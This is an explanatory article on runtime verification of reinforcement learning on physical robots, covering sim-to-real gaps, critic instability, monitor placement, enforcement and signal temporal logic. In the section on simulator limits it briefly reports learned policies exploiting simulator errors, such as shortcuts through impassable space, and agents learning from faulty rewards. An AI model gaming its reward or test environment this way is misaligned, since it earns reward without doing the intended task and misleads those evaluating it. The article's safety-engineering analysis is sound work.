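# Runtime verification of reinforcement learning on physical systems

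## Learning by trial and error on a real machine, and how a monitor watches it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for their results. Researchers have used it to make robots walk, grasp objects, plug in connectors and drive. When an agent keeps learning on a physical machine, its behaviour keeps changing after its engineers have finished testing it. Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour against precisely stated requirements while the system runs. It uses a monitor, a component that reads what the machine does during operation and can detect when the behaviour leaves the bounds the engineers set.

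As an example, a small vehicle has to learn to drive fast towards a wall and stop just short of it. The vehicle is moving at 2 m/s, and the agent makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The motor can accelerate the vehicle by at most 1 m/s². Its builders assume that the brakes slow it by 2 m/s², but the real value depends on the tyres and the floor.

### The learning loop

At each decision, the agent receives the state, here the vehicle's distance to the wall and its speed, and chooses an action, such as a command to accelerate or brake. The vehicle moves, and a tenth of a second later the agent receives the new state and a reward. The reward might include a small penalty for elapsed time, a bonus for standing still close to the wall and a large penalty for touching it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and is usually a neural network.

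The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (Tirumala et al., 2026) writes as a tuple (S, A, p, r, γ, ρ₀). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a) is the reward, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 50 decisions from now (five seconds, for the vehicle) counts for about 60% of its nominal size. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards without knowing p, which on a real machine is determined by the physics of the machine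 and its surroundings.

Most methods get there by way of a value function. V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. If the agent knew Q exactly, it could improve by picking the action with the highest Q in every state. It has only a learned estimate, the critic. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes a target

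y = r + γ V(s′),

the reward just received plus the estimated value of the place where the machine ended up, and shifts the critic's figure for Q(s, a) towards y. It then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. The two updates alternate for as long as learning lasts.

Off-policy algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. On-policy algorithms use only data from the current policy and discard older data. According to As and colleagues, reusing data often reduces the amount of experience needed by a factor of ten, which explains why work on real robots tends to use off-policy methods.

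An agent explores by drawing actions at random around the one it currently rates best, because otherwise it would never find out whether another action is better. The vehicle will therefore sometimes brake a little later than it ever has. The critic's estimate for that action is a guess until the vehicle has tried it, and errors in such guesses can compound. As and colleagues describe a "downward spiral" in which the critic overrates actions on which it has little data, the policy shifts towards those actions, and the robot ends up in states on which there is even less data.

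### Where the learning takes place

Engineers can train a policy in a simulator and freeze it before running it on the machine. Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, did this with a 30 cm silicone arm driven by air pressure. Because no fast and accurate simulator of such an arm exists, they recorded the arm's response to 400 random pressure settings over 2.2 hours, fitted a compact mathematical model to the recordings, and trained the policy in that model. Training took 3 hours, and they estimate by extrapolation that it would have taken 3 years on the arm itself. They then ran the policy on the arm without further learning.

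A policy can also start learning in a simulator and continue on the hardware. As and colleagues carried out more than 100 real training runs of this kind on a grasping arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car that has to park at a given spot as quickly as possible. The car closely resembles the vehicle at the wall. Its policy parked successfully in simulation but often overshot the goal on the real floor. This is an example of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in reality. Further learning on the hardware corrected the overshoot, but such learning can also make a fairly good policy worse. When the researchers updated the policy with every critic update, learning became unstable and performance did not improve on any of the three robots. Learning worked when they updated the policy once per 20 critic updates and in smaller steps.

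Learning on a real robot can start from a pretrained network instead of a simulator. In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and tuned it on ten human demonstrations per task. Within one to two hours of learning on the robot, it went from plugging in a charger in 1 of 20 attempts to all 20, and from stacking blocks in none of 20 attempts to 14.

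Finally, an agent can learn on the hardware from the start. In *A Walk in the Park*, by Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk in under 20 minutes at one indoor and three outdoor sites. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the software suite they published in *SERL* to train a robot arm to insert circuit boards, route cables and move objects between bins, which took 25 to 50 minutes per policy on average. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), also cites DayDreamer, a system with which a four-legged robot learned in one hour to right itself, stand and walk.

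These times are not directly comparable. The arm trained by As and colleagues reached almost perfect success after roughly ten minutes, including resets, but it had already trained extensively in simulation. Luo and colleagues used no simulator, but their method can draw half of each training batch from earlier data such as human demonstrations. Still, learning on hardware now fits into an afternoon, and an hour at ten decisions a second contains 36,000 decisions, far more than a person standing by could judge one at a time.

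### What hardware changes

Graphics processors cannot speed up the physical world, and a cluster cannot run it in parallel, as *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) points out. In simulation, As and colleagues trained their four-legged robot in 8,192 copies at once, but a physical robot has to take every step in real time. Kaundinya and colleagues note that each step also uses up some of the machine's mechanical life, and that soft robots, with repeated use, develop memory effects and lasting deformation that tend to end in failure. The machine may therefore be slightly different by the end of training.

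Between trials, something has to put the robot and its objects back where they started. A simulator does this by overwriting a few variables. On hardware it is a physical task, and the software suite from Luo and colleagues can train a second policy to undo the work of the main one, for instance by carrying the object back to the bin it started in. In the experiments of As and colleagues, a person did the resetting and also stood by to intervene for safety.

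Sensors capture only part of the state. Gao and colleagues give the example of a camera image, which shows an object's shape but leaves its mass, its friction and its contact with the gripper uncertain. The silicone arm can bend in infinitely many ways, but its motion-capture system reported only the positions of two points, a total of six numbers. The researchers had to combine each reading with two earlier ones to recover information about speed. The pressure in the arm's chambers also lagged behind the commanded pressure and fluctuated around it. A monitor on such a machine works from the same imperfect signals as the agent, and if it records only the commands, it will miss part of what the machine did.

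The most serious difference from simulation is that some failures have lasting effects. Gao and colleagues observe that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue. Luo and colleagues note that an overly stiff arm controller can bend the fragile pins on a circuit board, and they require the layer between policy and motors to be safe enough for the agent to try random actions. In a simulator, a vehicle can learn to avoid a wall by hitting it a thousand times. On a real floor, the reward function's penalty for contact does not protect the vehicle, because the agent learns from it only after a collision.

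### Specify, build, connect

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, divides the work into three steps: specify the behaviour, generate a monitor from the specification, and connect the monitor to the system.

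Specifying means turning a wish such as "do not hit the wall" into a property, a precise statement about traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of observations. The vehicle's trace might list distance to the wall, speed and command every tenth of a second, and the property might require the distance to be above zero in every entry. A property can refer only to what the trace records, so commands must be in the trace before anyone can specify a property about them.

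The monitor reads the trace and issues a verdict. Engineers usually use a tool to generate the monitor from a formula in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Bartocci and colleagues recommend automatic generation partly because the monitor belongs to the trusted part of the system. The monitor has to be correct because few guarantees hold for what it watches.

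Connecting the monitor to the system, or instrumentation, means installing the probes and software hooks that deliver observations to the monitor in the right order. Instrumentation should disturb the system as little as possible, since a monitor that shares the control computer can alter the timing it checks. A monitor can also work offline on a stored trace, but it then finds a violation only after the run has ended, as *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) notes.

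A monitor's verdict on a property takes one of three values: violated if no possible continuation of the trace so far could satisfy the property, satisfied if every possible continuation would, and "not yet decidable" otherwise. Leucker and Schallhart argue that two values would be misleading. A single contact refutes "the vehicle never touches the wall", but a monitor can never confirm this property, however long the vehicle drives without contact, because the next observation may violate it. A monitor can confirm "the vehicle comes to a standstill at some point" but never refute it. For "the vehicle does not move until the brake test is complete", a monitor can confirm or refute the property, depending on what it observes.

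A monitor can never give a final verdict on some properties, such as the requirement that every stop request eventually leads to a standstill. It cannot report a violation, because the standstill may still come, and it cannot confirm that the property holds, because another request may follow. If the standstill must come within three seconds, the monitor can report a violation when that time runs out.

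Because plain temporal logic contains no physics, these definitions count every continuation as possible, even one in which a vehicle at full speed stops instantly a few centimetres from a wall. The monitor therefore reports "violated" only when the vehicle hits the wall, too late to prevent the collision. To warn in time, a monitor must either check a stricter property or use knowledge of how the vehicle brakes. In the second case, its verdicts are only as reliable as the assumed braking deceleration of 2 m/s².

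Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, apply the same three steps to the learning process itself and name their verdicts violated, unverified and satisfied. In the standard usage, which Bartocci and colleagues follow, a verdict is normally final. Here, "violated" can change to "satisfied" once the agent has gathered enough experience, because the property concerns how well the agent has learned so far, and that can improve.

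### Testing, proof and enforcement

In testing, engineers choose inputs, run the system on them and compare the results with what they expected. A monitor checks only the situations the machine happens to meet, whereas a good tester would also seek out rare and dangerous ones. But the monitor stays in place after testing ends, which is why Leucker and Schallhart call runtime verification in a finished product "testing forever".

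Proof before deployment aims to cover more than monitoring does. Model checking, the main automatic method, examines every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system, while a monitor examines one execution of the real system. The proof needs a model, often with a huge number of states to examine, and it applies to the machine only as far as the model is correct. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, point out that systems proven correct under design assumptions may still fail when real conditions depart from them. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judge the alternative, testing and simulation alone, insufficient to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

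Learning makes the difficulty worse because the policy keeps changing. In the system of Yang and colleagues, the robot keeps working during training and receives a new version of its policy after every 20 updates of the critic and 5 of the policy. A proof about one version does not cover the next. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho give this as a reason for checking at runtime, since a property that held at design time may no longer hold as the agent learns from new data. But a requirement on the distance to the wall applies to every version of the policy, so the monitor that checks it does not need to change when the policy does.

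Runtime verification in the strict sense only observes and reports, while runtime enforcement also changes what the system does. Sarwar and colleagues illustrate enforcement with a cruise control that must keep a car more than 10 metres behind the car in front. The car starts 95 metres behind at 10 m/s, the leader drives at a constant 50 km/h, and a faulty controller keeps commanding acceleration. Without enforcement, the car eventually breaks the 10-metre limit. The enforcer permits acceleration only when the gap is above 100 metres, so it delays the first command from second 1.0 to second 1.29, when the gap reaches that distance. At 5.22 seconds the gap has shrunk below 100 metres again and no command is due, so the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed. It suppresses another acceleration command at 9 seconds and inserts a command to slow down at about 10.67 seconds, and the car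 stays more than 10 metres behind the leader throughout.

Monitors for learning robots can be passive or enforcing, and a wrong verdict does more harm when the monitor is enforcing. A false alarm from a passive monitor on the vehicle means that somebody reads a needless message. An enforcing monitor that raises a false alarm overrides the agent by replacing its proposed action before that action reaches the motor, so the vehicle brakes for no reason in the middle of a trial from which the agent is learning.

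## What testing in a simulator leaves unseen

An enforcing monitor that interrupts trials is worth its cost only if it catches failures that earlier tests missed. Engineers can run thousands of tests in a simulator without damaging anything, so it is fair to ask why those tests would not suffice. The argument that they do not suffice for a learning machine has three premises:

1. A simulator test shows that one fixed policy behaves well under one family of modelled dynamics.
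2. The real machine may move, sense or wear in ways that this family does not include.
3. An agent that keeps learning replaces the tested policy, sometimes after every trial.

A test result from a simulator may not hold on the physical machine if either the machine differs from the simulator's model or the policy has changed since the test.

The vehicle at the wall can fail in both ways. At the assumed braking of 2 m/s², it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s. If the tested policy brakes 1.1 metres before the wall, it passes every simulator test with 10 cm to spare. But on a dusty floor where the brakes achieve only 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 1.33 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. The vehicle can also crash on a floor that is exactly as modelled if the agent goes on learning. The reward favours stopping quickly and close to the wall, so an update could move the braking point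 to 0.95 metres, and the vehicle would then hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s. Even a perfect simulator would not have prevented this collision, because nobody had tested the updated policy.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that the phrase "sim-to-real gap" often merges. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, in motion and in sensing. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π:

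G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected discounted reward. A crude simulator can have a small performance gap if the policy tolerates the differences. But because G depends on π, a small gap for today's policy puts no limit on the gap for tomorrow's. J is also an average, so a small gap can hide a rare collision.

### The assumptions behind a test result

*Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum by van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), sorts the assumptions behind any such result into four classes. Its example is an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift based on the car's speed, engine speed and current gear, and receives a large reward for reaching 30 m/s quickly.

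- Environment: the car only moves forward, on slopes of at most 20%.
- Platform: the sensors do not fail and are accurate to within 5%, and the engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 revolutions per minute.
- Data: similar inputs call for similar outputs, and nobody is tampering with the system.
- Algorithm: the learning converges.

These assumptions depend on one another. A sensor may be as accurate as stated only within a certain temperature range. Outside that range, its readings become noisy, and the noise enters the training data, on which convergence depends. A bad reading spoils one output in a conventional program, but van Wesel and Goodloe point out that it can affect all later outputs in a learner.

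Because each update to the agent invalidates earlier verification, the memorandum assigns only two of the eight gearbox requirements to checks before deployment. Both concern convergence, which can be proved for arbitrary data. The other six, such as never shifting down from first gear, need checks at runtime. One of them, keeping the engine below 6,000 revolutions, also needs a model that predicts the effect of a shift. If the agent learns this model during training, the check relies on road conditions resembling training conditions, which is the weakness runtime checks were supposed to remedy. The gearbox is a toy example with no experiment behind it, but it shows how few requirements stay verified when the agent keeps learning.

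Simulators leave out many features of real robots. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, they rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage immediately reduces the torque a motor can deliver. They usually omit wear and heat, and they simplify contact between surfaces to keep the computation fast. They also tend to omit safety mechanisms such as virtual walls, so a policy may react badly when one engages on the real robot. The same may happen when an enforcing monitor intervenes, if the agent trained without it.

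Reinforcement learning can produce policies that earn reward by exploiting a simulator's errors. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites navigation policies that took shortcuts through space a real robot could not cross. Testing in the same simulator will not expose such a policy, because the test contains the same error. Other defects appear only on the physical robot. *HuMBLE* (2026), which presents a method for teaching humanoid robots to move, reports excessive stiffness in the ankles when the final policy first ran on a real robot. The team then added random terrain roughness to the simulation.

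### Verified networks in a real hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) examined how far a mathematical proof about a model carries over to a real vehicle. Their small racing car had to take a right-angle turn in a hallway, steering only by LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays. They wrote equations for the car's motion and for the distance each ray should report. They trained 12 neural networks on this model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its refinement TD3, and then froze the networks.

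The verification tool Verisig tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds from any starting point in a range 20 cm wide. Such a proof is stronger than a simulator test, which covers only the starting points tried. Verisig succeeded for ten of the twelve networks and did not finish for the other two. The networks used 21 laser rays, and Verisig could handle about 40, while a full scan has 1,081.

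The researchers then drove each network in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified.

| Algorithm | Proof | Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | completed | 4 | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| DDPG | not completed | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| TD3 | completed | 6 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
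| All | | 12 | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

One network with a completed proof crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway, while one without a proof was safe in eight. The choice of learning algorithm predicted safety there better than the proof did. The proofs were mathematically correct, but the equations left out reflections. When a surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports open space in that direction. In van Wesel and Goodloe's terms, a false assumption about the environment undermined the assumption about the sensor, and therefore the data the network used to steer. The networks were no longer learning, so a changed policy cannot explain any of these crashes.

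Ten runs per network in one hallway are a small sample, but the cause of the crashes is well established. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the turn in their simulation, they got similar crashes. The network that had always crashed in the unmodified hallway was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and one of the TD3 networks was safe in 83%. The simulator could therefore reproduce the fault once someone knew to include it. Even then, the researchers could not train a network that coped with it.

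### When learning resumes on the robot

Unlike the hallway experiment, the more than 100 real training runs by As and colleagues involved a policy that keeps changing. Before any further learning, all three robots did worse on hardware than in simulation. The arm, for example, found the cube and approached it but often failed to grasp and lift it. To rule out their own algorithm as the cause, the researchers also trained policies with PPO, the method engineers commonly use to train in simulators. PPO matched their algorithm in simulation, but on the robots it also fell well short of what further learning on hardware later achieved.

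The drop on the four-legged robot needs a qualification, because the researchers had deliberately trained it on a third of the usual range of forward-speed commands to leave room for improvement. In a separate experiment with the full range, they trained one policy in 128 simulated copies of the robot with randomly varied physics and another in 8,192. The two scored about the same in simulation. On the real robot, the policy from 128 copies was less stable and earned much lower rewards, while the one from 8,192 transferred well without further learning. The comparison supports training in large-scale simulation, but it also means that nobody could have picked the better policy from the simulator scores.

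Further learning can then make a policy worse through the "downward spiral", in which the critic's errors mislead the policy and take the robot into unfamiliar states. Moving to hardware can start the spiral immediately. Actions that worked well in simulation lead to different future rewards under the real physics, so the critic is wrong from the first trial, even about familiar situations. The researchers reproduced the spiral by mildly changing the physics of a simulated race car. With the standard algorithm, the critic overrated actions more and more widely as performance fell, while with their modified procedure most of its errors stayed close to zero.

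Their analysis explains what the modifications do. Let e be the distance between the critic's present parameters and those it would settle on for the current policy and data. Each critic update multiplies this distance by at most some factor q below 1. After M critic updates, the policy takes one step, with learning rate β. Compared with the step that a settled critic would have produced, the actual step is off by at most

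β · C · q^M · e,

where C measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic. If q were 0.9, one critic update would leave 90% of the error in place and 20 updates would leave 12%. Updating the policy only once per 20 critic updates, which had made learning work on all three robots, therefore reduces q^M, and the smaller steps reduce β. The bound is an approximation that holds near the settled critic, so it explains the instability without guaranteeing that the remedy will work.

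Two other remedies reduce e itself. The researchers kept the simulator data in the replay buffer, drew half of each training batch from those data at first, and phased them out over five trials. This made learning substantially faster and more stable. If simulator data are missing, the pretrained policy can first run unchanged for a few trials to fill the buffer. Five such trials helped the four-legged robot and the car, while the arm learned well without them. Even with these trials, training remained highly unstable without the slower policy updates.

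A similar problem occurs with large pretrained networks. *FORCE* (2026), a method for tuning these networks on robot arms, addresses a "cold-start" collapse in performance, which the paper describes as typical of the move from stored data to live learning.

Testing the pretrained policy could not have revealed the spiral, because the policies that failed did not exist yet. With the remedies, the policy changes more slowly and usually improves, but the agent still replaces the policy that was tested. The study by As and colleagues used three random seeds per setting and measured reward, not collisions, so its results concern the quality of learning more than safety. Engineers can at least track the critic's error while the robot learns.

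### What simulators can answer

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, call simulation the cheapest source of experience in robotics, with unlimited trials and safe failures. Simulation helps most with rare events. At a minute per trial, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials would take about a week of continuous running to appear on hardware, but a tester can start every simulated run with the fault already present. With importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and weight the results to reflect their real frequency. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recount how researchers have used this method to give a statistical guarantee of a self-driving policy's safety. That guarantee may be biased, because the real distribution of situations is hard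 to model.

Domain randomisation is the main way to address differences between the simulated machine and the real one. It means training in many simulated copies whose physics and sensing vary at random. For a legged robot, *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varies trunk mass, joint and ground friction, motor strength and action delay. It also delays the terrain readings by up to 60 milliseconds and pushes the robot at up to 0.3 m/s. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to work on the real machine.

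If the vehicle's builders varied the braking between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², a policy that never hits the wall in training would have to brake at least 1.33 metres away, and the dusty floor would no longer cause a collision. On the floor the builders had assumed, the vehicle would stop 33 cm short of the wall, an example of what He and Xu call the risk of conservatism. A wet floor that allows only 1.2 m/s² would still fall outside the tested values. Randomisation widens the range of dynamics a test covers, but it answers the argument only to the extent that the real machine falls within that range.

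Randomising a simulation does not help with effects that nobody modelled. Ivanov and colleagues randomised the starting conditions and added measurement noise, but neither resembles a lidar reading that shows open space where there is a wall. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot trained in simulation on 4,096 copies with varied friction and mass. Transfer to the real robot remained difficult until the developers added a model of the motors, trained on recordings from the real joints.

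Within these limits, the results are strong, especially for walking. He and Xu cite a four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes of simulated training and on rough ground in about twenty, and then walked on hardware. They also cite a racing drone that beat human world champions, although its training combined simulation with corrections from real flights. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) goes further, adapting policies for legged robots in dynamics learned from real-world data.

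Engineers can also measure how wrong a model is before they rely on it. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) gave small wheeled robots random commands at random positions and compared their motion with a simple model's prediction. With 95% confidence, the largest of 600 discrepancies exceeds at least 99.5% of new ones collected the same way. They then verified a controller in a simulation with added disturbances of up to that size. The controller succeeded in all 40 further runs on the real robots. A four-legged robot, with its own controller and separately measured discrepancy, succeeded in all ten of its runs.

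This handles the difference between the machine and the model well, but it assumes that states and commands keep coming from the same distribution as in the measurement. A learning agent changes that distribution and may come to spend much of its time in the half per cent that the bound does not cover. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the size of the gap vary with state and input, but so far they have compared a model only with a more detailed simulator.

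Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct simulated ones. They ran the same policy on 60 matching real and simulated tasks, estimated the simulator's bias from the differences, and applied the correction to hundreds of further simulated runs. This reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25%. For one of their policies, real and simulated outcomes had a correlation of 0.59 over four starting positions. When they dropped the hardest position, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation no longer reduced the number of hardware trials needed. The correlation also depends on the policy, so engineers would have to repeat the paired trials as a learning agent's policy changes.

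### Freezing the policy

Unlike these methods, freezing the policy before deployment stops it from changing. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that conventional verification then applies again, because the network gives the same output for the same input. This approach fits aviation regulation best. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, looks for evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared operational domain, and for configuration control, which keeps track of the version in use. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency's proposed guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later.

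A frozen policy can still adapt to some extent. He and Xu describe networks with fixed weights that infer current conditions from the robot's recent motion. One four-legged robot adjusts this way within a fraction of a second, and a humanoid walked outdoors and handled disturbances without any change to its weights. The rule that maps recent history to action is still the one that was tested. But the adaptation depends on whether training covered the kinds of variation the robot meets.

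Freezing the network prevents the agent from learning on the machine. The race car of As and colleagues would have kept overshooting its goal. The machine also still changes after the test, as brakes and joints wear. The hallway experiment shows how badly a frozen network can perform when the surroundings differ from the model.

Engineers could also briefly freeze each new version and test it in the simulator before letting it run. The robots of As and colleagues already learn in batches between trials, which leaves time for such a test. It would catch gross failures, such as a policy that has unlearned how to brake, but it would be a poor way to assess the fine corrections that are the reason for learning on hardware. If the real floor grips better than the simulated one, a policy that has correctly learned to brake later will hit the wall in the simulator, while if the real floor is more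 slippery, a policy that still brakes too late will pass.

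## Where a monitor attaches and how fast it must be

If a policy keeps learning on the machine, engineers have to judge it by the signals the machine produces as it runs. In each cycle of the control loop, sensor readings become an estimate of the state, the policy turns the estimate into an action, the motors carry out the action, and the learning algorithm uses the result to change the policy. A monitor can attach at any of these steps, and the properties it can check depend on the step.

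### Tap points from the sensors to the weights

A monitor attached to the raw sensor readings can check whether the sensors are working. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes such a monitor for an unmanned helicopter of the German Aerospace Center. The monitor reports a violation when fewer than ten satellite position readings arrive within three seconds. It also integrates the measured acceleration twice to get a second position, and raises an alarm if the two positions differ by more than half a metre. This cross-check helps because a wrong reading can look plausible on its own. In one test, people pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, and its satellite receiver reported speeds wrong by up to 1.5 m/s, mainly because of signal reflections.

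The state estimate combines the readings into the quantities used in most requirements, such as position, speed and distance to the wall. The helicopter's monitor uses the estimated position to check that the aircraft stays inside a permitted area. On one recorded mission, the flight path crossed the boundary several times, and Baumeister and colleagues give flawed position estimates as a possible reason. A monitor that reads only the estimate cannot tell whether the helicopter has left the area or the estimate is wrong.

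A monitor can check the policy's proposed action before it reaches the motors. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on simulated grids with water hazards. The monitor blocked any proposed step forward when the agent faced water. The monitored agent never entered the water in 150 random grids with ten training runs each. Without the monitor, the same agent entered the water thousands of times per run on average, even counting only the runs in which it eventually learned the task. The experiment assumed perfect perception, and the result of a step forward on a grid is easier to predict than the result of an acceleration command on a real vehicle.

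The executed action is the one that reaches the machine, and it differs from the proposed action after every override. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, argues that logs must distinguish the two, because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. Suppose the vehicle completes 100 trials without touching the wall. A log of executed actions shows 100 good stops. If a separate log of proposed actions shows that the monitor had to brake for the agent in 40 of those trials, the policy is not ready to drive alone. A log of proposed actions alone would be just as misleading, because the vehicle would appear to slow down in response to a command to accelerate.

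A monitor attached to the reward can compare the reward the agent receives with the rest of the trace. If the vehicle receives the bonus for standing still while its measured speed is above zero, the reward program or a sensor is faulty. Zhou and colleagues warn that automatic success detectors and learned rewards may not reflect what physically happened, and an agent that learns from an incorrect reward will get better at the wrong task.

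A monitor at the replay buffer can check that each stored transition has plausible timestamps and contains the action the machine executed. If it has access to the policy and past transitions, it can also assess how well the agent is learning. A monitor at the weight update can reject invalid numbers, measure how much the policy has changed and write a version number into the trace. Zhou and colleagues call for records that link each version of a system to the physical conditions, interventions and outcomes behind its safety assessment. Engineers can use such records to find out whether a series of near misses began with a particular update.

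### Passive monitors and monitors in the command path

A passive monitor receives copies of the signals. The helicopter already had a data logger that collected the position estimate and the position sensors' readings at up to 100 Hz. The logger had spare capacity, and the team made it forward the data to a monitor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The chip shares neither processor time nor memory with the flight software. If the monitor fails, the helicopter loses its warnings but continues to fly as before.

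A monitor between the agent and the actuator, such as the one on the simulated grids, receives every command and decides whether to pass it on. Its computing time delays every command, and if it crashes, the motors receive no commands unless the designers have planned for a crash. It also has to decide before the next command is due, whereas a passive monitor can take longer to reach a difficult verdict.

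### Robustness as a margin

For a machine that is still learning, it helps to know how close it came to a limit as well as whether it crossed it. Signal temporal logic can express both. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, it compares functions of the state with thresholds and adds time intervals to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the vehicle at the wall, the formula

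□[0, 0.5] (d > 0.3)

means that the distance d stays above 0.3 m at every moment of the next half second. Each formula has a robustness score, whose sign gives the verdict and whose size gives the margin. For the condition d > 0.3, the score is d − 0.3. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score in the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

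Suppose the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and stops 0.32 m from the wall. The table shows the six readings from its distance sensor during the last half second of braking. The last two columns show how the result changes if each reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 m.

| Time (s) | Measured distance (m) | Margin (m) | Possible margin with sensing error (m) | More than 0.3 m away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
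| 0.0 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.32 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.23 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | undecidable |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | undecidable |

With a perfect sensor, the robustness of the whole trace is its smallest margin, 0.02 m, so the vehicle has met the property. Before the half second ends, a monitor can bound the final robustness. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) defines these bounds as the lowest and highest values that any continuation of the trace could produce. After the third reading, the upper bound is 0.11 m. The lower bound is −0.3 m because the logic alone does not rule out the vehicle reaching the wall. The two bounds meet at 0.02 m with the last reading.

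### When sensing errors make the verdict undecidable

Given the sensing error, the last reading of 0.32 m means the true distance is between 0.27 and 0.37 m, so the robustness of the trace is between −0.03 and 0.07 m. Since this interval contains zero, the monitor can neither confirm nor refute the property. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) computes such intervals for whole formulas and demonstrates the method on an uncertain trace from a hardware experiment.

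The earlier verdict was open because the trace was unfinished, and more readings would settle it. Here, any reading between 0.25 and 0.35 m leaves the verdict open even though the trace is complete. To be safe, an enforcing monitor has to treat these readings as violations, which raises the limit on the sensor's scale from 0.30 to 0.35 m. Because the reward favours stopping close to the wall, a successful agent will produce more and more readings in this range.

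Part of the uncertainty is avoidable. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) splits a sensor's error into a fixed but unknown offset and a random error that varies between readings. Suppose the 0.05 m consists of an offset of up to 0.04 m and a random error of up to 0.01 m. To calculate speed, the monitor subtracts two readings taken 0.1 s apart. Simple interval arithmetic adds the errors of both readings to get 0.10 m, which makes the speed uncertain by 1 m/s. But the offset is the same in both readings and cancels out, leaving at most 0.02 m of random error and an uncertainty of 0.2 m/s. The paper's method keeps each error as a symbol in the equations, so such cancellations happen automatically.

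A monitor that must give a verdict immediately can also base it on the proportion of possible positions that lie beyond the limit. In one example, a warehouse robot's monitor raises an alarm only if that proportion exceeds 65%. The proportion for the vehicle's last reading is 30%, so there would be no alarm. A threshold of 65% avoids false alarms but misses some violations, so designers who fear a collision would choose a much lower one.

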